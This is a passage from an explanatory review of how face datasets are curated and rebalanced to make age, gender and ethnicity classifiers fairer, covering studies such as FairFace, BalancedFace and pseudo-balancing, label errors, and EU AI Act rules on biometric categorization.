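The ethnicity score rose by 44 points. About 61% of the rise came with random pooling, 30% with balancing ages, and only 9% with balancing ethnicity and gender, the step the method is named for. The gender score rose by 20 points, 77% of which came with random pooling. The age error fell by a year with pooling and then barely changed.

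The contribution of pooling is probably overstated, because "None" differs from the other settings in more than its training data. Its MAE of 5.05 equals the average of the four same-collection errors in the cross-dataset test, so each of its models was tested on different photographs. Small test groups lower the fairness score by chance alone, and MORPH-2 has very few Asian faces. "None" also averages only the two older networks, whereas the other settings average four, including the newer ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

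The last three rows give a cleaner but narrow comparison. The curated set includes nearly the whole pool, so any two selections of that size share at least 86% of their images, and "Random" differs from the full procedure in at most 14%. For such a small change in the images, a gain of 17 points in the ethnicity score with no loss of accuracy is large. Most of the gain came from balancing the ages. The final step added four points, or four ages in a hundred, and Cao and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would show whether a difference of that size exceeds chance.

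Balancing ages can make predictions fairer across ethnic groups because photo collections differ in their age profiles. If most of the Asian faces in a pool are young and most of the Black faces are middle-aged, a network can learn to guess lower ages for Asian faces. Balancing at each year of age weakens that shortcut.

Some cells stayed short of photographs even so, and Cao and colleagues went on to fill them with altered copies.

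### Collecting new photographs: FairFace

Pooling collections can't supply faces that none of them has. Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace by searching for such faces, using the country where a picture was taken as a guide.

1. They started from YFCC-100M, a public set of 100 million Flickr images and videos, and ran a face detector over it without selecting by topic or search term.
2. They labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random and estimated the ethnic makeup of each country's pictures.
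3. They adjusted how many images they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped drawing from the United States and Europe.
4. Three paid workers judged the ethnicity, gender and age band of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer stood. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped the image if these disagreed too.
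5. They trained a model on the resulting labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and checked by hand every image where the model and the workers differed.

They kept faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels and used only pictures whose licences permit reuse and alteration, including for commercial purposes.

FairFace compared its dataset with three older collections by training the same network, ResNet-34, on each of the four. The older collections were UTKFace, LFWA+ (about 13,000 newspaper photographs) and CelebA (about 200,000 pictures of celebrities). The test faces came from three other sets, with 5,000 from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, 8,000 from news outlets, and 8,000 from a study of protests. The table shows the percentage of each group whose gender the models got right.

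| Group | Women, UTKFace model | Women, FairFace model | Men, UTKFace model | Men, FairFace model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.4 | 95.4 | 92.6 | 96.7 |
| Black | 79.5 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| East Asian | 82.4 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 79.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Latino | 82.1 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 97.7 |
| Indian | 74.2 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 73.0 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 99.1 |

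Accuracy rose for thirteen of the fourteen groups and fell by 1.2 points for Indian men. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 24.8 points to 11.8, mostly because the weaker groups improved. Models trained on the other two collections did worse. The LFWA+ model classified gender correctly for 97.4% of Black men but only 43.2% of Black women, which is below chance. CelebA has more women than men, and its model was more accurate for women, classifying 93.9% of East Asian women correctly but 65.3% of East Asian men.

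FairFace is about five times the size of UTKFace, so Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained on subsets of it. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images identified gender correctly for 92.1% of women and 92.7% of men. The UTKFace model, trained on more images, got 84.3% and 93.1%. The choice of photographs therefore closed nearly all of the gender gap without a larger dataset. Training on the full FairFace set raised both figures by about three points. The model trained on CelebA did worse than the FairFace model, even though CelebA is larger.

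It is less clear why the FairFace pictures were better, but balance and variety are both possible reasons. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured variety by how far apart the faces in each collection lie in the internal representation of a face recognition network, and found that UTKFace had more faces that were nearly alike. However, this measure is itself biased. LFWA+ appeared very varied although most of its faces are White, and Kärkkäinen and Joo suspect this is because the network was trained mostly on White faces and so learned to tell them apart.

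The test sets may also have favoured FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo describe them as coming from completely different sources, but also say that FairFace includes some images from Twitter and online newspapers. Paid workers labelled both the FairFace images and the test images, so a model trained on FairFace will have learned the same labelling habits. This probably matters little for gender but may matter more for age, where the FairFace model chose the right band for 53.6% of faces and the UTKFace model for 31.4%.

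Even on UTKFace's own test images, the FairFace model predicted gender slightly more accurately than the model trained on UTKFace, with 93.9% accuracy against 92.5% for non-White faces. Ethnicity remained hard to predict, and the FairFace model correctly labelled only about a quarter of the Latino faces in the outside test sets.

### Merging collections cell by cell: BalancedFace

FairFace balances ethnicity, but it doesn't have an equal number of images for every combination of ethnicity, gender and age. Bahiru and colleagues created BalancedFace with that aim. They merged FairFace and UTKFace, added images from other public collections for combinations that had too few, and then sampled to even out the numbers. They report 189 combinations, but their own list of groups gives 270, or 180 without the "other" gender.

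The same gender classifier was trained separately on UTKFace, FairFace and BalancedFace. Moving from FairFace to BalancedFace more than halved the TPR gap among women of different ethnicities, but reduced the gap among men only from 7.9 points to 6.5. The table gives each group's TPR in percent.

| Group | Women, FairFace | Women, BalancedFace | Men, FairFace | Men, BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
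| White | 79.2 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Black | 65.0 | 72.1 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian | 84.5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Indian | 75.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

Six of the ten groups gained and four lost. Black women and East Asian men, who had previously had the worst results among women and men respectively, gained the most. East Asian women and Black men lost the most, but their losses were smaller than those gains.

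A similar trade-off appeared among people aged 60 to 69, where the TPR for women rose from 57.9% to 63.2% and the TPR for men fell from 88.4% to 85.5%. Disparate impact for that age group, measured against people in their twenties, improved from 0.69 to 0.77, still below the 0.8 threshold. Children were difficult for every model. The BalancedFace model recognized 54.8% of boys aged 3 to 9 as male, a little better than chance.

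These comparisons are weaker than they look, because each model appears to have been tested on different photographs. Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A shared test set would have produced results for ages 0 to 2 and over 70 for every model, but they report none for the FairFace and UTKFace models. If Black women in the BalancedFace test images happen to be easier to classify than those in FairFace, the gap shrinks even if the model is no better. Testing all three models on the same photographs would remove this problem.

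Separate test sets would also explain why Bahiru and colleagues say that BalancedFace slightly reduced overall accuracy, even though its average accuracy over the ten groups in the table is about a point higher than FairFace's. The overall figure for BalancedFace probably includes infants, whose gender the model predicted correctly only 68% of the time.

The paper is also unclear about what the intervention was. In the abstract, Bahiru and colleagues describe BalancedFace as using only real, unedited images, but in the results section they mention "sampling and augmentation techniques". In the method section they describe a training objective that penalizes gaps in true positive rate between groups, but they describe the experiment itself as ordinary training. If the experiment used augmentation or that objective, the results can't be credited to curation alone.

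Finally, the classifiers were weak. Bahiru and colleagues froze the main part of a small network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the last layers, so the network could not adapt its image features to faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo's FairFace model classified about 95% of faces correctly in its own tests, compared with roughly 75% for Bahiru and colleagues' classifiers. A stronger network might respond differently to the same change in the data.

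### Repeating and removing photographs

Without new photographs, developers can still rebalance a dataset by oversampling, which repeats images of the smaller groups, or undersampling, which discards images of the larger ones. Panić, Marjanović and Bezdan (2024), in *Ethnic Representation Matters*, tested both for age estimation, using a VGG-19 network pretrained on ImageNet.

The researchers used APPA-REAL, which has 6,686 White, 674 Asian and 231 Black faces, and a version of UTKFace. They balanced each collection by repeating Black and Asian images until all three groups were the same size. They then removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of one group at a time, training a new model at each step. Including the models trained on the original and balanced sets, this gave 32 models per collection. They measured fairness by the standard deviation of the three groups' mean absolute errors, where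 a lower value means the errors are more equal.

| APPA-REAL training set | White MAE | Black MAE | Asian MAE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.42 | 6.45 | 6.86 | 0.20 |
| Equal, by repeating images | 6.45 | 6.97 | 6.57 | 0.22 |
| Equal, then 20% of White images removed | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.07 | 0.04 |
| Equal, then all White images removed | 9.13 | 7.32 | 6.98 | 0.94 |

Oversampling didn't help, and the error for Black faces rose by half a year. This is plausible because each Black face must appear about 29 times to match the White group, and the repeats contain no information about how other Black people age. Panić (2025) reanalysed the same experiments in *The Impact of Demographic Composition in UTKFace and APPA-REAL Datasets on Fairness* and suggests that the network overfitted to the repeated pictures.

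The most equal model came from removing a fifth of the White images. Panić and his co-authors take this as evidence for trimming the majority group, both in the original study and in its journal version, *Addressing Demographic Bias in Age Estimation Models through Optimized Dataset Composition* (2024). But this model levelled down, as its predictions were worse than the original model's for all three groups, by about 0.7 years for White and Black faces and 0.2 years for Asian ones.

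The same happened on UTKFace. The original errors were 5.38 years for White faces, 5.04 for Black faces and 3.67 for Asian faces. Repeating images to equalize the groups increased the standard deviation of these errors from 0.74 to 0.86. The most equal model, with a standard deviation of 0.30, came from removing 90% of the Asian images, although Asian faces were already the smallest group. Its error rose to about 5.0 years for Asian faces and 5.73 for White faces. Panić acknowledges that this equalizes the groups by making performance worse. The model would be a poor choice for an age check despite its low standard deviation.

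Chance may also explain why the winning mixtures did best. Removing Black images from the oversampled APPA-REAL set mostly removes duplicates. If the removal was random, about 95% of the distinct faces would survive even a 90% cut, so the nine models with cuts of 10% to 90% would have seen nearly the same Black faces. Yet their errors for that group ranged from 6.78 to 7.88 years in no clear order, with the lowest at a 60% cut and the highest at a 20% cut. This variation suggests noise from training and from a test set with very few Black faces. Training 32 models once each and picking the one with the smallest spread on the test images will produce a small spread even if its mixture is no better than the others.

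Cuts to the White group are more informative because its images were not duplicates. The error for White faces rose fairly steadily, from 6.45 years with all of the group's images to 7.24 with half, 8.39 with a tenth and 9.13 with none. On UTKFace, removing a group entirely raised its error by 33% for White faces, 31% for Asian faces and 17% for Black faces, compared with the original set.

How much should the size of a group matter? Panić proposes a baseline, the error gap that one would expect from numbers alone. If groups A and B have $n_A$ and $n_B$ training images, then

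$$\frac{\text{MAE}_A}{\text{MAE}_B} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_B}{n_A}}$$

Any gap beyond this baseline would point to another cause. Panić doesn't calculate the baseline, but the published counts allow it. On APPA-REAL, the formula predicts that the error for Black faces should be 5.4 times the error for White faces, but the actual ratio was 1.0. On UTKFace, it predicts a ratio of 1.7 between Asian and White faces, but the actual ratio was about 0.7. The formula assumes the network learns about each group in isolation. In practice, a network applies much of what it learns from one group's wrinkles and jawlines to the others, and some groups' pictures are easier. Panić suggests that the Asian faces in UTKFace may differ in age, which would fit the finding that age is easier to estimate from young faces.

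### Imbalance inside a category

Panić and his co-authors counted UTKFace's Indian faces as Black to match APPA-REAL's three categories. These faces make up 3,975 (47%) of the 8,501 images in their "Black" group. The MAE for that group is therefore an average over two populations, and the published results don't show whether the error was the same for both.

Any category can hide an imbalance, even one that researchers did not create by merging others. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines the single "Indian" category that FairFace and UTKFace use. India has 28 states and 8 union territories, and a dataset could have as many Indian as White faces while drawing nearly all the Indian faces from a few regions.

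They built a collection balanced by region and gender:

1. They queried Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, for Indian citizens with a recorded birthplace and an openly licensed picture.
2. Where this produced too few faces, as for Mizoram, Tripura and Ladakh, they ran image searches such as the name of the state followed by "woman face" and checked the results by hand.
3. They detected and cropped the faces and discarded black-and-white pictures and cartoons.
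4. They fixed the number at 100 faces per gender per region, which makes 7,200 images. Where they had fewer than 100, they filled the gap with flipped, rotated or recoloured copies.
5. They doubled the set to 14,400 with further colour changes.

The balance is partly nominal because some regions reach 100 by repetition. People with a Wikidata entry and a photograph also tend to be public figures, and birthplace is a rough guide to ancestry in a country with much internal migration.

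Mohsin and colleagues used the collection to audit CLIP and similar models, which score how well a picture matches a phrase. They had each model rank the faces by similarity to "Indian person" and looked at the top 500. In several model families, five regions (Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat) supplied 45% to 50% of these faces, compared with the 14% expected under equal treatment. Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim, in the north-east, typically had one to three faces each, compared with an expected 14 faces. In another test, one version of OpenAI's CLIP matched each face to either "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate". It labelled 87% of the faces from Assam "Indian" but only 22% of those from Arunachal Pradesh.

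The study then reduced the skew by adjusting the models' internal representations, without retraining on balanced data. It shows that some regions can be overrepresented within a category. It reports no results for age or gender estimation, so it doesn't show that balancing a category by region would make those estimates more accurate. It does give a reason to distrust a small accuracy gap between "Indian" and "White" faces, since most of the Indian test faces may come from a few states.

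### Balancing every training step

All these methods determine the training set before training begins. A developer can instead leave the collection as it is and control which images the network sees at each step. *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) does this with hard examples, which are images the network is likely to confuse.

Suppose the task is to predict gender and the aim is to keep ethnicity from influencing the answer. Each training step proceeds like this:

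1. Pick a gender and an ethnicity at random, say White women, and choose 16 varied pictures of them. These are the anchors.
2. Choose 16 hard positives, which are women of other ethnicities who look as *unlike* the anchors as possible.
3. Choose 16 hard negatives, which are White men who look as *like* the anchors as possible.
4. Adjust the network so that its internal descriptions of the anchors and the hard positives move together, and those of the anchors and the hard negatives move apart.

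Each training step uses 16 pictures of each kind, so the proportions in the collection matter much less. After this phase, Majee and Iyer freeze the network and train a small classifier on top of it in the ordinary way.

The selection relies on submodular functions, which give a score $f$ to a set of pictures and satisfy

$$f(A) + f(B) \geq f(A \cup B) + f(A \cap B)$$

for any two sets $A$ and $B$. In practice this means diminishing returns. A picture adds less to the score when the set already contains similar ones, so a program that maximizes the score avoids near-duplicates. The same functions supply the training objective. With anchors $A$, hard positives $P$ and hard negatives $N$, the network learns to minimize

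$$I_f(A; N \mid P) = f(A \cup P) + f(N \cup P) - f(A \cup P \cup N) - f(P)$$

which is the overlap between the anchors and the hard negatives that the hard positives do not already account for. In the example, it is whatever makes White women and White men look alike to the network but is absent from other women.

Most of the published figures are for CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive and the groups were men and women. Majee and Iyer score fairness by differences in true and false positive rates between the groups, so lower is better. Ordinary training scored 27.8 with 79.6% accuracy, and their full method scored 5.6 with 81.3%.

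Most of that improvement came from the change of objective, not from curation. With the new objective and randomly picked pictures, the fairness score was 5.7 and the accuracy 80.3%. With young and older people as the groups, choosing hard examples made the fairness score slightly worse, at 9.9 against 9.0 for random picks. Hard examples did help a standard contrastive objective, which groups images by class without regard to ethnicity or gender, but they only lowered its score from 30.5 to 24.6 for men and women.

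Majee and Iyer also predicted gender on UTKFace, after skewing the training data so that one ethnic group had two, three or four times as many men as women and the other had the reverse ratio. They tested on evenly balanced images. Their method was fairer and more accurate than the earlier methods at every level of skew. But they treat ethnicity as White or not White and don't report accuracy for each group, so the results don't show which group gained. The method also needs a group label for every training image, and choosing the examples can slow each training step.

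## Where group labels come from, and balancing without them

Nearly every method in the previous section requires labels for the ethnicity, gender or age of each person pictured. These labels can come from the people in the photographs, paid workers who look at the pictures, or a classifier. Each source introduces its own kind of error, which carries over into the balanced set.

### Asking the people photographed

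Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Data vendors recruited people to submit photographs of themselves and to state their age, pronouns and ancestry. The consent forms covered the processing of biometric data. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment, which at the median was 12 times the local minimum wage. Of the 27 other datasets that Xiang and colleagues examined, only four mention consent, and the makers of seven have withdrawn their datasets.

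FHIBE is a test set, and far too small to train a face classifier. Dividing it by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Participants contributed about six pictures each, so nine images may show only two people. Even if all nine showed different people, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score ten points higher or lower by chance. Everyone in FHIBE is between 18 and 75, so it can't be used to measure how often an age check admits minors. Xiang and colleagues used it to test models on eight tasks, such as face detection and face verification, but not on age, gender or ethnicity estimation.

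Its geography is also unusual, with 44.7% of the images coming from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. Casual Conversations, the consent-based collection on which Elobaid tested vision-language models, comes entirely from North America.

Spending more on self-reported labels would not make them all predictable from photos. A person's ancestry need not match what strangers see in their face, so a label can be correct but impossible to predict from the picture.

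### Asking paid workers

Workers labelled each face in FairFace by its appearance. Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin colour, which software can measure without human judgement, but rejected it because it changes with lighting, varies widely within each group, and doesn't separate East Asian from White faces. They count Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, while acknowledging that others often treat it as an ethnicity, based on shared culture.

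Their rule that two of three workers must agree reduces random errors. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are right about 90% of the time. The rule doesn't correct mistakes that workers share, and the later check against a model trained on the same labels would miss any shared mistakes the model had learned.

Shared mistakes seem common for some categories. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, showed 19 people 300 faces each from image generators, 50 for each of six categories, and counted the category named in the prompt as the correct answer. The raters recognized 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and they called Latino faces "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" about equally often.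 Some of this confusion comes from the pictures, because two of the generators produced Indian faces that looked Latino.

Categories can also be too broad to be useful. *About Face* (2021), a survey of face datasets, mentions DiveFace, which was intended for training unbiased face recognition but sorts everyone into three ethnic groups.

### Using an existing classifier

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often use the FairFace classifier, a network that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on their dataset. Before using it to label 56,000 generated faces, Wei and colleagues tested it on real photographs from the Chicago Face Database, where it got gender right for 97.0% of people and ethnicity for 90.0%.

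The 90% figure for ethnicity covers only four categories. Accuracy was much lower for Latino and Indian faces, so Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others". The figure therefore doesn't apply to a dataset that uses FairFace's seven categories. The test was also fairly easy, since the Chicago Face Database shows people from the shoulders up, facing the camera. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's outside tests, their model classified only about a quarter of Latino faces correctly.

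For age, Wei and colleagues used broad bands such as 20 to 39. The classifier chose the right band for 86% of faces in FACES, a collection of adults, but for only 73% on average across FACES, APPA-REAL and FG-NET. Most mistakes put a person in a neighbouring band.

They also measured why some ethnic categories are hard to separate. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists over a group is the group's centroid. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the centroids of two groups, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ measure how widely each group's faces scatter around its centroid, the separation is

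$$S_{ij} = \frac{d(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}}$$

$S$ was 5.96 to 7.02 between White, Black and Asian faces. It was only 0.11 to 0.48 between Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces, so the distance between any two of these centroids was less than half the typical scatter within a group. Wei and colleagues conclude that no classifier could reliably tell these three groups apart from a picture. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because the numbers come from the FairFace classifier, and a network trained on labels that confused these groups would also place them close together.

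### How label errors distort the balance

An accuracy of 97% sounds good enough for balancing, but its effect depends on how rare the group is. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of the pool, $s$ the share of its members whom the classifier recognizes, and $f$ the share of other people whom it wrongly puts in the group. Then the proportion of faces labelled as the group that really belong to it is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

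Label errors do the most damage to scarce groups, which are the ones that balancing is meant to help. If 90% of 10,000 photographs are of men, a classifier that is right for 97% of each gender will label 970 women and 270 men as women, so 22% of the faces labelled as women are men. A developer who matches these 1,240 faces with 1,240 labelled as men gets a set that is half female according to its labels but actually 39% female. If the original photographs had been evenly split, only 3% of the faces labelled as women would have been men.

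Error rates also differ between groups. In the outside tests described earlier, the FairFace model correctly classified 87.3% of East Asian men and 99.1% of Middle Eastern men. If each pool were half male, about 12% of the East Asian faces labeled female would be men, compared with 1% of the Middle Eastern faces labeled female. A developer could therefore use the same number of pictures for both groups and still train on much worse labels for one of them.

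Wrong group labels in a test set usually make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is right for 95% of group A and 75% of group B, and a tenth of the faces under each label belong to the other group. The measured accuracies will be 93% and 77%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

### Whether to read gender and ethnicity from faces at all

Xiang and colleagues call race and gender complex social constructs, and argue that guessing them from pictures can entrench stereotypes, harm people who are misclassified, and undermine any work that relies on the guesses. *Fairness Without Labels* cites the concern that people may find it more insulting when a machine misgenders them than when a person does, because machines seem objective. Gender classifiers also have no correct answer for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. FHIBE records pronouns, in six categories,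 instead of gender.

Nobody can find a gap between groups without knowing who is in each group. Xiang and colleagues describe the options for a developer who wants to check a model for such gaps. Public datasets with detailed labels carry legal or ethical risks, and the consent-based ones are few and limited. Outsiders can't inspect proprietary datasets. Some withdrawn datasets still circulate in altered forms. The remaining option is not to check at all. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that some developers have taken it, and calls this attitude "ethics nihilism".

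Wei and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that racial categories are socially constructed and depend on time and place, and they use them only to measure broad patterns. That is a reasonable defence of counting faces in a dataset or comparing error rates, but it doesn't justify a product that tells a shop each customer's ethnicity. An audit doesn't need such a product, because self-reported labels on the test photographs would be enough.

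*A View From Somewhere* (2023) tried to avoid categories by having people judge how similar faces looked. A network trained to predict these judgements could then classify facial attributes, although nobody had labelled them. But the researchers still used demographic labels from algorithms and annotators to describe how diverse their pictures were.

### What European Union law allows

The EU's AI Act treats selling an ethnicity classifier differently from labelling a dataset. Article 5 bans biometric categorization systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use the system, and the system must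 be a biometric categorization system, categorize individuals, do so from biometric data, and infer one of the listed characteristics. Gender and age aren't on the list, so the ban doesn't cover a system that estimates only those.

The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This appears to cover a laboratory that sorts its training photographs by ethnicity to balance them, although the examples in Recital 30, in the Act's preamble, are hair colour and eye colour. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, summarizes the European Commission's guidelines as allowing such labelling when "strictly necessary", a condition that is not in the exemption itself. The requirement that the data be lawfully acquired may be harder to meet. Xiang and colleagues warn that many dataset makers wrongly assume a Creative Commons licence settles privacy questions,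 and FairFace relied on such licences for its Flickr pictures.

The Act changed in 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, they took effect on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, and left the wording on biometric categorization alone. It did replace the rule on using sensitive data to correct bias. The old rule, Article 10(5), applied only to providers of high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties. The new Article 4a also covers organizations that deploy those systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It concerns special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin but not gender or age. An organization may process such data when this is strictly necessary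 to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and modern security measures such as pseudonymization protect it.
3. Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
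5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition may require a developer to consider generated faces before collecting data on real people's ethnicity. The fourth seems to prohibit publishing a dataset labelled under this permission, and the fifth means that a later audit may need new labels. Article 4a allows organizations other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but doesn't require them to. Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities recommended using such data only when strictly necessary and within clear limits, as the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test.

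### Pseudo-balancing

Developers who can't get labels can use a model's own predictions instead. Such a prediction, used as if it were a true label, is a pseudo-label. *Fairness Without Labels* proposes pseudo-balancing, which draws equal numbers of predicted men and predicted women:

1. Start with a gender classifier trained on some labelled collection.
2. Run it on a large set of unlabelled faces. Each prediction comes with a confidence, the probability that the model gives to its answer.
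3. Keep the faces whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.9.
4. Divide these into predicted men and predicted women, and draw the same number at random from each.
5. Retrain the classifier on this sample, treating the predictions as correct.
6. Return to step 2 with the retrained model.

The main version uses FixMatch, which trains the network to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy of each picture as it made for a lightly altered copy.

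The starting model was a small network, ResNet-18, trained on 47,000 labelled faces from the website Kaggle. The unlabelled set was FairFace's 86,744 training images with their gender labels hidden. The test set was 2,504 faces, half of them women, from All-Age-Faces, a mostly East Asian collection. Step 4 balances only gender. The FairFace images were already balanced by ethnicity because Kärkkäinen and Joo had paid people to label them, so the experiment still relied partly on human labels.

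The table gives the percentage of test faces whose gender each model predicted correctly, and the selection rate (the lower accuracy divided by the higher). FlexMatch is a variant of FixMatch that lowers the confidence threshold for whichever gender the model is slower to learn.

| Training | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 97.94 | 48.61 | 49.63 |
| FixMatch, no balancing | 97.35 | 54.12 | 55.59 |
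| FixMatch, pseudo-balancing | 82.37 | 77.26 | 93.80 |
| FlexMatch, no balancing | 67.75 | 90.61 | 74.77 |
| FlexMatch, pseudo-balancing | 89.62 | 77.10 | 86.03 |
| True FairFace labels | 95.36 | 79.71 | 83.59 |

The method cut the gender accuracy gap from 49.3 points to 5.1, or by about 90%, and raised overall accuracy by 6.5 points. The abstract reports that it "reduces the gender accuracy gap by 44.17%", but that figure is the rise in the selection rate in percentage points, from 49.63% to 93.80%.

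About a third of the narrowing came from a 15.6-point fall in men's accuracy, and the rest came from a 28.7-point rise in women's. In the test set, the model misclassified about 360 fewer women and 195 more men. With FlexMatch, pseudo-balancing raised women's accuracy just as much and lowered men's by only 8.3 points. The FlexMatch version has the lower selection rate of the two, but is clearly the better classifier.

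Fine-tuning on FairFace's own gender labels gave higher accuracy than pseudo-balancing with FixMatch for both men and women, but a lower selection rate. Accuracy for women was 79.71% with FairFace's true labels and 77.26% with pseudo-labels, so pseudo-labels gave about 92% of the improvement that true labels did. For men, the gap was 13 points. Further training on a mixture of Kaggle and All-Age-Faces pictures brought accuracy above 96% for both genders, but some of those pictures came from the same collection as the test faces.

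### Why the first model's errors decide the outcome

Balancing changes how many faces carry each pseudo-label but doesn't correct wrong labels. Of every 1,000 faces in FairFace, 530 show men and 470 show women. If the starting model made mistakes at the same rate as on All-Age-Faces, and no confidence threshold were applied, it would label 519 of the men and 242 of the women as male, and 228 women and 11 men as female. Training on all 1,000 faces would mean using 25% wrong labels, nearly all of them women labeled as men. Drawing 239 faces with each label would lower the share of wrong labels to 18% and raise the share of faces labeled female from a quarter to half, but about a third of the faces labeled male would still show women.

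Repeating the process can make these errors worse. Without balancing, one round at a threshold of 0.9 raised women's accuracy from 48.61% to 65.37%, but after repeated rounds it was 54.12%, probably because the model kept adding confident but wrong examples of women labelled as men. Balancing addressed this problem on the full FairFace pool.

Balancing failed when the researchers used a pool of 6,141 East Asian women and no men. With FixMatch at the same threshold, overall accuracy was 81.30% without balancing and 71.63% with it. Women's accuracy was 74.60% without it and 44.10% with it, worse than the starting model's. (One sentence of the paper marks both overall figures as runs with balancing, but its table shows that 81.30 is the run without. The second figure is also doubtful, since the accuracies for men and women average 67.2.)

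Every "man" in that pool is a woman the model misclassified, so drawing equal numbers of "men" and "women" makes exactly half of the training labels wrong. That share stays the same as the model improves, unless it makes no confident mistakes and there are no "men" to draw. For example, if a later version classifies 90% of the women correctly, training without balancing uses 10% wrong labels. Balancing matches the 100 misclassified women in every 1,000 with 100 correctly classified ones, so 50% of the labels are wrong.

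*Fairness Without Labels* attributes the problem with East Asian faces to the starting model's poor grasp of them, and suggests that its training gave it a better grasp of Black faces. The sex ratio of the pools is a simpler explanation, because East Asian faces were a problem only when the pool contained no men. In a pool of East Asian men and women, the balanced run reached 65.61% for women, 17 points above the starting model. In a pool of Black men and women, where equal numbers were roughly right, balancing raised women's accuracy from 43.66% to 52.10%.

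The evidence isn't entirely consistent, however. With FlexMatch, balancing the pool of East Asian women raised overall accuracy from 56.04% to 71.87%. FlexMatch was also erratic on a half-sized FairFace pool with equal numbers of men and women, where it recognized only 40.05% of women even with balancing.

Some of the variation in these results is noise. When a classifier chooses between two genders, its confidence is always at least 0.5, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 both accept every face. Single unbalanced rounds at these two thresholds should be the same experiment, yet women's accuracy was 57.13% in one and 60.46% in the other. Differences of three points between single runs therefore mean little, but the 30-point drop for East Asian women is far larger.

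A developer who wants to use pseudo-balancing should first estimate the share of women in the unlabelled pool. Labelling 400 randomly chosen faces would give that share to within about five percentage points.

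## Altered copies of photographs, filtered by distance from the training data

Curation can only redistribute existing photographs, and some of Cao and colleagues' cells still had too few faces, especially at old ages. Developers commonly fill such gaps with altered copies of their pictures. The copies are easy to produce, but they can lower a network's accuracy on some classes of picture while raising its average accuracy. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that scores each copy by its distance from the network's training data and discards the most distant ones.

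### Ordinary augmentation

An altered copy normally keeps the label of its original. If a photograph of a 70-year-old woman comes up in training tilted by a few degrees, then darker, then slightly enlarged, always with the label 70, the network learns to ignore tilt, lighting and scale. The usual alterations are:

- Random resized cropping, which cuts a random rectangle out of the picture and enlarges it to the network's input size. A widely used setting lets the rectangle cover as little as 8% of the picture.
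- Affine changes, which rotate, shift, stretch or scale the picture. Many developers also flip it left to right.
- Colour changes, which adjust brightness, contrast and saturation.
- Mixing, which combines two pictures and their labels. Mixup blends them like a double exposure, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into the other.

Training software usually alters a picture differently each time it is used, so the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice and has less opportunity to memorize it. Smith (2020) argues in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias* that age and gender networks with good published results are strongly overfit to the characteristics of their datasets.

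### Why some classes lose accuracy

Most of the evidence that augmentation can hurt comes from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of ordinary objects. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained five networks with random crops and five with a fixed central crop, and compared them in all 25 pairings. On average, 12.3% of classes did worse with random crops. Some of those losses were due to chance, but 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairings. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "maillot", a swimsuit, lost 21. The researchers found no pattern to which classes did worse.

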